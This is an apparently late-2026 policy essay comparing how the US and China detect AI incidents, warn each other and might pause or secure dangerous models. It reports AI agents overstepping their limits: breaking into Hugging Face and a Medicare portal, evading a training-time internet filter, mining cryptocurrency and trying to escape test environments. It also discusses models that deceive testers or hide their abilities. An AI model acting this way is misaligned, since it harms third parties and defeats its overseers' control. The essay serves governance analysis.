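OpenAI handled the next stage better. It let METR and Redwood Research examine what had happened, and all three published reports on August 26. As a result, outsiders know far more about this failure than they would have learned from a company press release.

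An earlier break-in took longer to come to light. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the break-in. The company therefore took between six and ten weeks to find out, which suggests poor monitoring, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. It may have spent some of that time confirming the facts, but a government with a compromised health portal would surely have preferred an early, uncertain warning.

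Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. Hugging Face's announcement two weeks earlier may have helped prompt the disclosure, since one company's bad news gives its competitors a reason to search their own records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In March an AI agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without the permission of the engineer using it. A colleague followed the advice, and for about two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta's staff noticed and fixed the problem, and the public learned of it from The Information, a technology news site.

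| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from the victim |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 (Australian government) |
| Claude models breach three organisations | from April | by July 30 | July 30 |
| OpenAI agent gets past a filter in training | September 20 | by September 25 | by September 25 |

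OpenAI responded fastest in the last case in the table. An agent in a training run evaded a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it told the public and announced a wider pause. It may have been learning from the summer's failures. By then the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee chairman were also investigating it, so it had good reason to act quickly.

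All these cases were discovered because something crossed a boundary that somebody could check, such as another company's server. If a model quietly did its safety research badly, there would be no victim to report it. The incidents therefore show how warnings about break-ins get passed on, and they probably make the companies look better at noticing subtler faults than they are.

### Why China has disclosed so few incidents

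The clearest Chinese case comes from a team linked to Alibaba. At the end of 2025 it posted a paper on ROME, an agent it had trained to carry out long computing tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The engineers first suspected an ordinary security problem, but when they compared the alerts with their training records, they found that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had also used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, which no task had required.

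A Chinese company's monitoring worked, and its engineers found the cause and published it, though apparently no law required them to. But they did so in one part of a long technical paper, and foreign reporters covered it about two months later. A regulator who relied on such papers would hear of a dangerous agent long after the training run had finished.

Chinese officials gave much louder warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people had given access to their files and accounts. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March the authorities told state agencies and banks not to install it on office computers. These warnings came quickly and reached many people. But OpenClaw was a foreign product with visible flaws, and criticising it embarrassed nobody important. Officials might hesitate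 to criticise a Chinese company in which the state had invested.

The public record contains little from China to compare with the American cases, apart from ROME and the misbehaviour that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot described in their own papers. This may be because incidents there are rare, Chinese agents are too weak to break into much, or companies don't disclose them.

A shortage of chips could explain much of why fewer incidents are reported in China. American developers have about sixteen times as much compute as Chinese ones. If incidents rise in proportion to the compute that agents use, there would be about one Chinese incident for every sixteen American ones, even if the agents were equally capable and the companies equally open. Weaker Chinese agents would lower the number further. In Alibaba's September tests, its own model and Z.ai's both tried to leave their test environments,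 which is evidence against the idea that Chinese agents behave better.

Time will help show whether China has reported few incidents because its models are less capable or because its companies conceal them. If Chinese models are six to eight months behind, they should become capable of something like the Hugging Face attack between January and March 2027. If companies running large numbers of agents still report nothing long after that, concealment would look more likely. Researchers can already run a Chinese open-weight model in a copy of the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped. If it escapes as often as an American model, good behaviour can't explain why China has reported so few incidents.

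Victims can also expose break-ins. A hacked company in Germany has no reason to protect a Chinese laboratory, just as Hugging Face had none to protect OpenAI. No foreign victim appears to have publicly traced an accidental break-in to a Chinese developer's agents. This is weak evidence that large incidents abroad have been rare, but it isn't evidence about agents that attacked other computers inside China or never left the laboratory.

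Public counts of AI incidents can't settle the question either. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which had recorded 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by August, 306 of them in July. Such a count can include only cases that someone has made public, so it will make a secretive country look safer than it is.

### Do dictators hear bad news?

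Many political scientists would expect secrecy to be a bigger problem in China. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe describes the "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him. Officials whose careers depend on their superiors have similar reasons to hide failures, and each level of government can remove more of the bad news before passing a report up.

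The Chernobyl disaster is the standard example of a warning that did not reach the people able to act on it. In 1983, tests at another Soviet plant showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise a reactor's power instead of cutting it. The designers knew of the flaw, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was. On April 26, 1986, they pressed the emergency shutdown button and the power surged. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. An AI developer's engineers could be in the operators' position if another laboratory found that a standard method of shutting down a model made it more likely to resist, and kept the result secret.

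China's handling of early COVID-19 is an example closer to its present system. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When doctors in Wuhan saw a new pneumonia in December 2019, local health officials wanted to control the reporting, and the hospitals deferred to them. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned some former classmates in a private chat, and police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false rumours. In January, Wuhan reported no new cases for more than a week during local political meetings.

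Beijing heard about the outbreak by the end of December, partly because notices from Wuhan's health authority leaked online. On January 14 the national health minister privately told provincial officials how serious it was. Six days later the public learned that the virus was spreading between people. The warning reached the leadership quickly but left out much of the evidence, and the leadership then kept what it knew from the public.

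China's leaders know about this problem and have set up other ways to get information. Reporters at Xinhua, the state news agency, write confidential bulletins for officials on subjects that newspapers can't cover. Scholars send leaders policy memos, and a leader who likes one may write instructions in the margin. Citizens can petition higher levels of government, and the Party sends inspection teams to the provinces. Censors also leave some information online for leaders to read. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that censors allowed a lot of harsh criticism of officials and mostly removed posts that might lead people to act together.

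These channels still pass through people with something to hide. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Kaiping Chen (2018) compared the internal reports that a Chinese monitoring agency sent to senior officials with the complaints that citizens had posted online. The agency tended to leave out complaints of corruption that implicated lower officials or people connected with them through patronage. It seldom lied, because leaving these complaints out was enough to conceal them. Officials in a city that owned a share of its best-known AI company would have the same reason to leave out an alarming report.

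The channels also work best for problems that many people can see. If a factory poisons a river, thousands of villagers can complain, and a local official can't easily silence them all. But if an unreleased model deceived its testers, perhaps ten engineers would know, and no reporter would hear of it unless one of them spoke. Several prominent Chinese AI scientists are well connected enough that they might still get a memo to Xi Jinping within days, so a warning that one of them believed and was willing to sign could travel faster in China than in the United States.

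### The same failures in America

Three months before Chernobyl, the officials who made the final decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger did not know that engineers had advised against it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned NASA that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold, and recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that a failure could cost lives. NASA managers objected to the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

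Nobody at Thiokol feared arrest, but the company wanted to keep an important customer happy, NASA wanted to keep to its schedule, and both had got used to seeing damaged seals after successful flights. An AI developer in a race would be under much the same pressure, and its managers could get used to small acts of deception by the AI that had not yet done any harm.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a company can also keep information from its regulator. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. It later made the software much more powerful, but key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration did not find out, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software at all. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. They kept it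 running. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China's aviation regulator was the first to ground the plane, two days before the American regulator did.

Americans learned what had gone wrong at NASA and Boeing because commissions, congressional committees and courts could force people to testify, and then published what they found. There has been no comparable inquiry into the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. Such inquiries come too late to save those who have already died, and it might be impossible to hold one after losing control of a superintelligence. But they would be valuable if one of its predecessors failed first, and here the United States has a clear advantage.

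### Speaking up and speaking out

An employee who sees a danger can tell a manager, a board or a regulator. This is quicker than telling the public, and it protects secrets that a rival might want. If the people in charge won't listen, the employee can fall back on going public.

American AI companies have at times made it difficult for employees to give warnings. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that could cause them to lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him partly because he sent its board a memo about weak security, but OpenAI denied that this was a reason. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI developers to promise not to punish people who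 raised concerns about risks.

The thirteen argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough, because it mostly protects people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Training a dangerous model may break no law. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they reasonably believe that their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger, even if the employer has broken no law. They can report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on what is being done to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter.

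This is a good law for people who speak up, but it doesn't specifically protect an engineer who calls a newspaper, and it leaves out most staff whose jobs have nothing to do with these risks. An engineer fired over a warning can still find a lawyer, a reporter and probably another employer, so a threat of dismissal is less effective than it would be in a country with one powerful employer or a controlled press.

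Chinese policy also encourages people to speak up. In 2019 the State Council called for a whistleblower system that would give large rewards and strict protection to company insiders who reported serious violations or major hidden risks. An engineer at a Chinese developer could take a warning to the CAC on that basis. Protection is much less likely for someone who gives a warning outside official channels. Li Wenliang was reprimanded even though he had told only a private group, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand after his death caused national outrage. An engineer who told a foreign reporter about a fault in a state-backed model could be prosecuted for revealing secrets.

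Companies face a similar restriction. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly informed the ministry. Chinese developers will have concluded that they should tell Beijing first, and perhaps let Beijing decide whether foreigners are told at all.

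If the leadership wants to know about dangerous models, this habit could get a warning to the top very quickly. But if a manager or local official stops the warning, the engineer has few safe places to take it.

### A hotline between the two countries

A system that escaped in one country could appear first on the other's networks, so the people able to stop it might need to hear from a rival. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, whose next round was due in November.

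Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms that the two sides had held a first dialogue, as part of their trade talks, six days before the announcement. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, led the talks. Both men can reach their presidents, but neither runs an agency that tests models or investigates hacking.

A near miss at sea may have made the hotline more urgent, though neither government has linked the two. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the mission cancelled. The incident involved a chatbot's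 error, not a loss of control. The correction reached American commanders just in time, but China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing of the incident when reporters asked months later.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not said which events would lead to a call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would count as serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo told VOA he expects one trigger to be an agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither example covers a model that deceived its developer during training but has not yet attacked anyone, though that warning would leave the most time to act.

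According to Huxiu, China also wants to avoid a channel in which Washington alone decides what counts as a serious threat. A shared definition would be hard to write. Covering every attempt by a model to escape from a test would require each government to tell its main rival how capable its unreleased models were, but if the definition covered only attacks that had done great damage, warnings would come too late.

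Triolo points out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement, although the Super Intelligence Force is building a reporting system and California has its own rules. China is ahead on reporting ordinary hacking. Since November 2025, its network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Neither that rule nor TC260's incident guidelines clearly covers an AI that deceives people without causing other harm.

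If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese ministry in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials could have called Washington on July 13. The Americans would have sincerely replied that they knew of no attack, because OpenAI didn't trace it until July 20. If the case had taken as long as the Australian one, they might have gone on denying it until September. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. Officials can't do that over a phone line unless the person answering can get records from the developer within hours. Triolo thinks each side would need technical staff to do this.

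Trump and Xi made little visible progress when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. When an interviewer asked what the minimum safeguards would involve, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

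The most specific result was an understanding about war. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It also would not help word of a faulty model get from a laboratory to a government.

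The officials' own dialogue was to follow on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December neither government appeared to have published an outcome or confirmed that the meeting took place. Until the two sides agree on what to report and who will answer, an American or Chinese official who learned that a system had escaped would have to improvise the call. The official would also need permission to tell a rival that their own country had lost control of its best system.

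## Which country's leaders would be more willing to stop?

American developers stopped or delayed work on their own models several times in 2026 for safety reasons, but President Trump said the country would not put on the brakes. In China, Xi Jinping has called for measures against loss of control, but nobody has reported that his government or a leading Chinese developer halted a training run because the model might be misaligned. Company leaders therefore seem the most willing to stop in the United States, while in China it may be government leaders.

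### Victor Shih's argument

Shih, the political scientist at UC San Diego, gave the main reason to expect willingness in China in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. He did not set it out formally, but it has three steps:

1. The Communist Party treats any power that it doesn't control as a threat.
2. A very capable AI could become such a power, or give somebody else one.
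3. The Party will therefore develop ways of stopping AI alongside AI itself, and will place people who can use them in government agencies and companies.

Shih bases the first step on decades of studying the Party. He thinks its leaders will accept slower growth, and even deaths, to avoid losing power. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, has a similar view. He says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) that he can think of no regime that plans for the worst case as much as the Party does under Xi.

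For the third step, Shih relies on a remark by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Shih expects Ding to oversee any large Chinese AI project because he runs the Party's science and technology commission and the office of its cybersecurity commission. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) gives the official summary of Ding's answer to a question about AI after his speech at Davos in January 2025. Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brake worked. He added that China would not engage in "excessive international competition".

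Shih also says that every major Chinese internet company has a team that can shut down its service, and he is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can do the same. He infers this about DeepSeek from how other companies work, and does not claim to have met these people or seen a document about them. He predicts that similar staff will be posted throughout the economy.

### What would the brakes be for?

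Patel asked what would make DeepSeek's team shut down an AI. Shih gave the example of one that produced material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, faster than censors could contain it. The company would then have to stop it from generating new images and videos. But a misaligned model could answer every political question as the censors want while hiding its abilities from its testers, and a team trained to look for subversive content would have no reason to stop it.

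Shih also talks mostly about people who might use AI against the Party. He comes close to describing a different danger, an AI that takes power for itself, when he imagines somebody doing something that makes the AI "take off".

This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. A person with the authority to shut down a service could also shut down a misaligned system, if somebody explained the danger in time. Leaders who feared that a rival had planted a secret loyalty in a model would also want tests for hidden goals. But a switch that cuts off a public chatbot may not stop a model in training.

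A second objection is that the Party also sees AI as a source of power. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI, though he also called for new laws and monitoring of the risks. Shih himself thinks Xi personally wants to beat the United States in technology. The authorities were enthusiastic when DeepSeek became famous, and Shih expects them to help it get chips. If a ruler hopes AI will censor, police and administer the country better than people can, he has a reason to take risks to get it.

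Even Ding's comparison can support either reading. Shih takes it to mean that Ding won't go all out until he has brakes. But people fit good brakes partly so that they can drive faster. Ding went on to say that China already had robust regulatory systems and was confident of managing AI well, and a leader who believes that may feel free to accelerate.

### What Xi has said

Xi's warnings became more specific during 2026. In January he told officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, but that China must not let it "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) places what appears to be the same speech at the Central Party School on January 20. The official summary of a Politburo session ten days later is much milder. In the translation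 published by the Washington think tank CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to guard against "related risks" while leaving new industries room to grow.

On July 8 Xi Jinping told a meeting of scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (Trivium China, 2026) describes this as a change in tone, from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong. Nine days later he opened the Shanghai conference with a speech that contains his fullest public statement on control, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). He asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems, said that AI must always remain under human control, and called for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control".

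The same speech is mostly about growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability, and he never mentioned slowing down or stopping. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), a summary published the same day, keeps the line about human control but omits the one about loss of control. Any summary leaves things out, but the ministry evidently did not consider that line one of his main points.

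The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* disagree about how much to infer from Xi's speech. Rebecca Arcesati, who doubts that Xi had alignment in mind, points to an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal. It defined human control much more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Kendra Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' speeches and has now moved up. She thinks Chinese officials treated dangerous models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and are taking the problem more seriously as those models approach the frontier. She can't tell whether the change is sincere or an attempt to impress foreign governments.

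If Lu is right about the cause, Chinese leaders should be more worried by the time a Chinese company is close to superintelligence than they are today. They seem relaxed while Chinese models are six to eight months behind the best, but the comparison assumes that China reaches superintelligence first, and they might be much less relaxed once a Chinese company has the best model in the world.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, is more hopeful. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) collects Chinese statements going back to 2017 as evidence that China wants to coordinate, though MIRI had an interest in choosing encouraging ones. A country that is willing to coordinate also may not be willing to stop alone, which it might have to do if its own system misbehaved and its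 rival refused to wait.

### What his advisers and companies think

Xi will probably depend on advisers to tell him how serious the danger from a suspect model is, and most of them have not treated loss of control as urgent.

In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low risk. According to Concordia AI, the ranking method weighs how severe a risk is, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. This is sensible for data leaks and faulty chatbots, but it works badly for a disaster that could happen only once, because the risk keeps its low rank until the technology matures, and by then there may be little time left to prepare. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, was the expert who briefed the Politburo on future industries in January 2026.

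CAICT's own testing seems to have moved away from the subject. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that an update a year later reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The November report, however, listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models.

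Other advisers want the state to prepare for a stop. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of one of the proposed AI laws, has argued that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular systems, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed in November 2025 that countries agree on emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. But Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law, and the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

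In September 2025, Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people involved in writing Chinese policy had said to him that they were thinking about AI safety but had not made up their minds about it. After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, his contacts disagreed about the effect in Beijing. Some said officials saw it as one more cybersecurity problem, and others said officials were shaken.

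Sheehan also describes a pattern in how the Party has handled new technology. The Party first secures control over what people can say with the technology, then spreads it through the economy, and only afterwards deals with the wider harm. With the internet, it tightened censorship between about 2012 and 2014, then promoted online business, and cracked down on the large technology companies around 2020. With AI, he thinks the first stage ran from 2021 to 2023 and the last is just beginning. Gewirtz expects a broad crackdown on AI companies eventually. The internet precedent shows that Chinese leaders will accept large economic losses to restrain an industry, but they may let it grow for years first.

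Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and they are unlikely to stop before the government tells them to. Graylin also found that they usually define artificial general intelligence (AGI) modestly, as a system smart enough to do human work. In the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo is more optimistic. He calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and thinks Chinese discussion of the subject has changed a great deal in a year. The two are partly describing different people, since Graylin talked mostly to companies, which would be the first to face the decision to stop, and Triolo writes mainly about the institutes that test models.

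### The pauses of 2026

American companies had a poor record of stopping before 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that July.

Anthropic had made the firmest promise, pledging to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). The company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

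The voluntary pauses began six months later, after developers found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. This table includes the one comparable Chinese decision, Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | one kind of training for its latest models | two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | its largest planned training run of that kind | until August 28 |
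| Anthropic, August | outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | several weeks |
| Z.ai, August | publication of GLM-5.3's weights | two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | until it trusts new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date announced |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) covers the wider pause in September.

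The August pauses are limited evidence of a willingness to stop. They were short and covered only part of each company's work, and the companies had just suffered public embarrassment. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. An agent that attacks strangers' servers is also a commercial and legal problem, so a company might restrain it without caring much about losing control of a superintelligence.

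OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of willingness to stop. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own tests found this alignment fault before any customer could use the model. The company gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, although not releasing a model is easier than not building it.

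In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could not take the last two alone. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay as a sign that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared. The release was consistent with his call for a slower pace rather than a halt, but it shows how far even the most worried executives are from stopping.

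Some of their employees would go further. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, though the employees' letter of June 2024 had not asked for a halt. An American executive who wanted to continue with a suspect system would have to persuade such employees to keep working on it, or replace them.

### Trump, Congress and the voters

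The American government has been much less willing to stop than the companies. Gewirtz, who served the administration's opponents, recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety when they took office, but he also says that they became more serious after Anthropic briefed them on Mythos. Trump was still rejecting restraint in September, when he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

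The actions of Trump's government have been less consistent than his words. Its export controls forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June, and in November he promised "joint guardrails" with China. He might well order a stop if an adviser he trusted told him that a model threatened him or the country. But officials who have heard him promise never to slow AI down may hesitate to warn him.

Trump's views also matter for a limited time, since his term ends in January 2029. Politicians who want stricter rules have some public support. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But Gallup didn't mention losing to China in the question, and Congress has not yet turned this preference into law.

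The Chinese public seems to put less pressure on its leaders to stop than the American public does. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* includes a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China mostly reach educated people in cities, and respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Still, there would probably be little public demand for a Chinese leader to stop a famous company's work, though he would need less public support to do so than an American politician would.

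### Distrust of the Party as a reason for confidence

Some people who fear a rogue superintelligence conclude from Shih's argument that the more someone believes the Party cares only about keeping power, the more they should trust it to stop a machine that could take that power away. They reason that if most superintelligences would be uncontrollable by default, China getting there first might be no worse than the United States doing so, and perhaps safer.

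Those who think China's leaders would be more willing to stop point to how China has behaved while trailing. Chinese regulators have blocked their own companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, whereas a government determined to win quickly would take every chip it could get. Chinese courts have also ruled for workers whose employers replaced them with AI, which makes the technology less profitable. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, interprets Xi's emphasis on openness as rejecting the idea that a few months' lead decides everything. Leaders who reject that idea should see less to lose from a pause than Americans do.

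These examples show that Chinese leaders will slow AI to get something else they want, but neither policy was a response to a model that might be misaligned. Gewirtz attributes the ban on buying chips to fear of giving Washington leverage, and a country that expects a long race has good reason to build its own chip industry first. Protecting jobs slows the use of AI in offices but does little to slow the labs developing it.

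Critics of the argument also doubt that the state would stop development in time, because an official posted to a laboratory might not recognise a misaligned system, or might keep quiet about it. They concede that China might have merged its developers under the state before it took the lead, which would remove the pressure of competition between them. But they expect any Chinese lead to be narrow, and both countries to race recklessly for first place.

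The argument is right that a government can be careful with its citizens without being careful with a dangerous machine, and the other way round. People often assume that a democracy would be more careful with the machine because it is more careful with its citizens. A selfish ruler may be quite reliable about guarding against threats to himself, but it is less certain that he would recognise a superintelligence as one.

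### When the rival is weeks behind

Stopping is easier for a country with a large lead. Suppose an official thinks that a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control of the superintelligence, and that a three-month pause would make the system safe. If the country is eight months ahead, the pause might raise the rival's chance of winning by five percentage points, so the official should pause if the chance of losing control is above 2.5%. If the country is only three weeks ahead, the pause might raise the rival's chance by 60 points, and the official should pause only if the chance of losing control is above 30%. With the same three-week lead, an official who thought the two outcomes equally bad should pause only if that chance is above 60%. These figures are invented, but they show how a warning that would persuade a country to pause when it is far ahead might not persuade it when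 a rival is close.

Anthropic's policy reflects this reasoning by making a pause depend on a significant lead. There is also some evidence that companies will stop briefly without one. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, when Anthropic was about level with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Intelligence Index that the research firm Artificial Analysis published on September 7. A six-month delay would be a different decision, and OpenAI's executives may fear losing to Anthropic much less than American officials fear losing to China.

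If the United States reached superintelligence first on its present course, its nearest foreign rival would be months behind, so American companies would mostly be worried about each other. An executive who stopped alone could lose the lead to a less careful American competitor. A long pause would therefore probably require the government to restrain the other companies, and the current president has shown little interest in doing that.

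If China reached superintelligence first, domestic rivals would be less of a problem for its leaders, because they could order every Chinese developer to stop. But unless the Americans had paused, they would probably be close behind and have more chips. Shih's premise that the Party treats any power it doesn't control as a threat therefore weakens his conclusion, because an American superintelligence would also be a threat, and a more familiar one than a Chinese system that its developers couldn't control. Xi could stop and risk being overtaken by the United States, or continue and risk losing control of a system that his engineers still described as useful.

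A mutual pause would make the choice to stop easier for both countries, since neither would fall behind. The Chinese experts Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Sheehan had very low expectations of a deal in which each country stops because the other does. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced no such deal.

Without one, an American developer seems somewhat more likely to stop for a fault that only its engineers can see, at least for a few weeks. China's leaders seem more likely than Trump to order a long halt if they become convinced that a system threatens their rule. They would need convincing early, before the Americans were so close that stopping would look like surrender.

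## Could each country keep the system from being stolen, sabotaged or released?

An order to stop a superintelligence does little good unless it reaches every copy, and copies are easy to make. A model with two trillion parameters, about the size of the largest Chinese ones, takes up two terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. If ten groups run copies, the developer can correct only its own.

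Neither country has shown that it could keep a superintelligence from the other's best spies. They differ more clearly on release, because leading American developers keep their strongest models closed while most Chinese developers publish theirs.

### How hard is a model to steal?

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) define five security levels. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop a certain kind of attacker from stealing the weights.

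| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | skilled professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal gangs and disloyal employees | $1 million |
| 4 | ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | the top agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

A rival's spies would surely make a superintelligence a top priority, so its owner would need level 5 security. The laboratory would keep the weights on isolated computers in a guarded building and let very few people near them. Its engineers would check the hardware for tampering and assume that some of their colleagues might be spies. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

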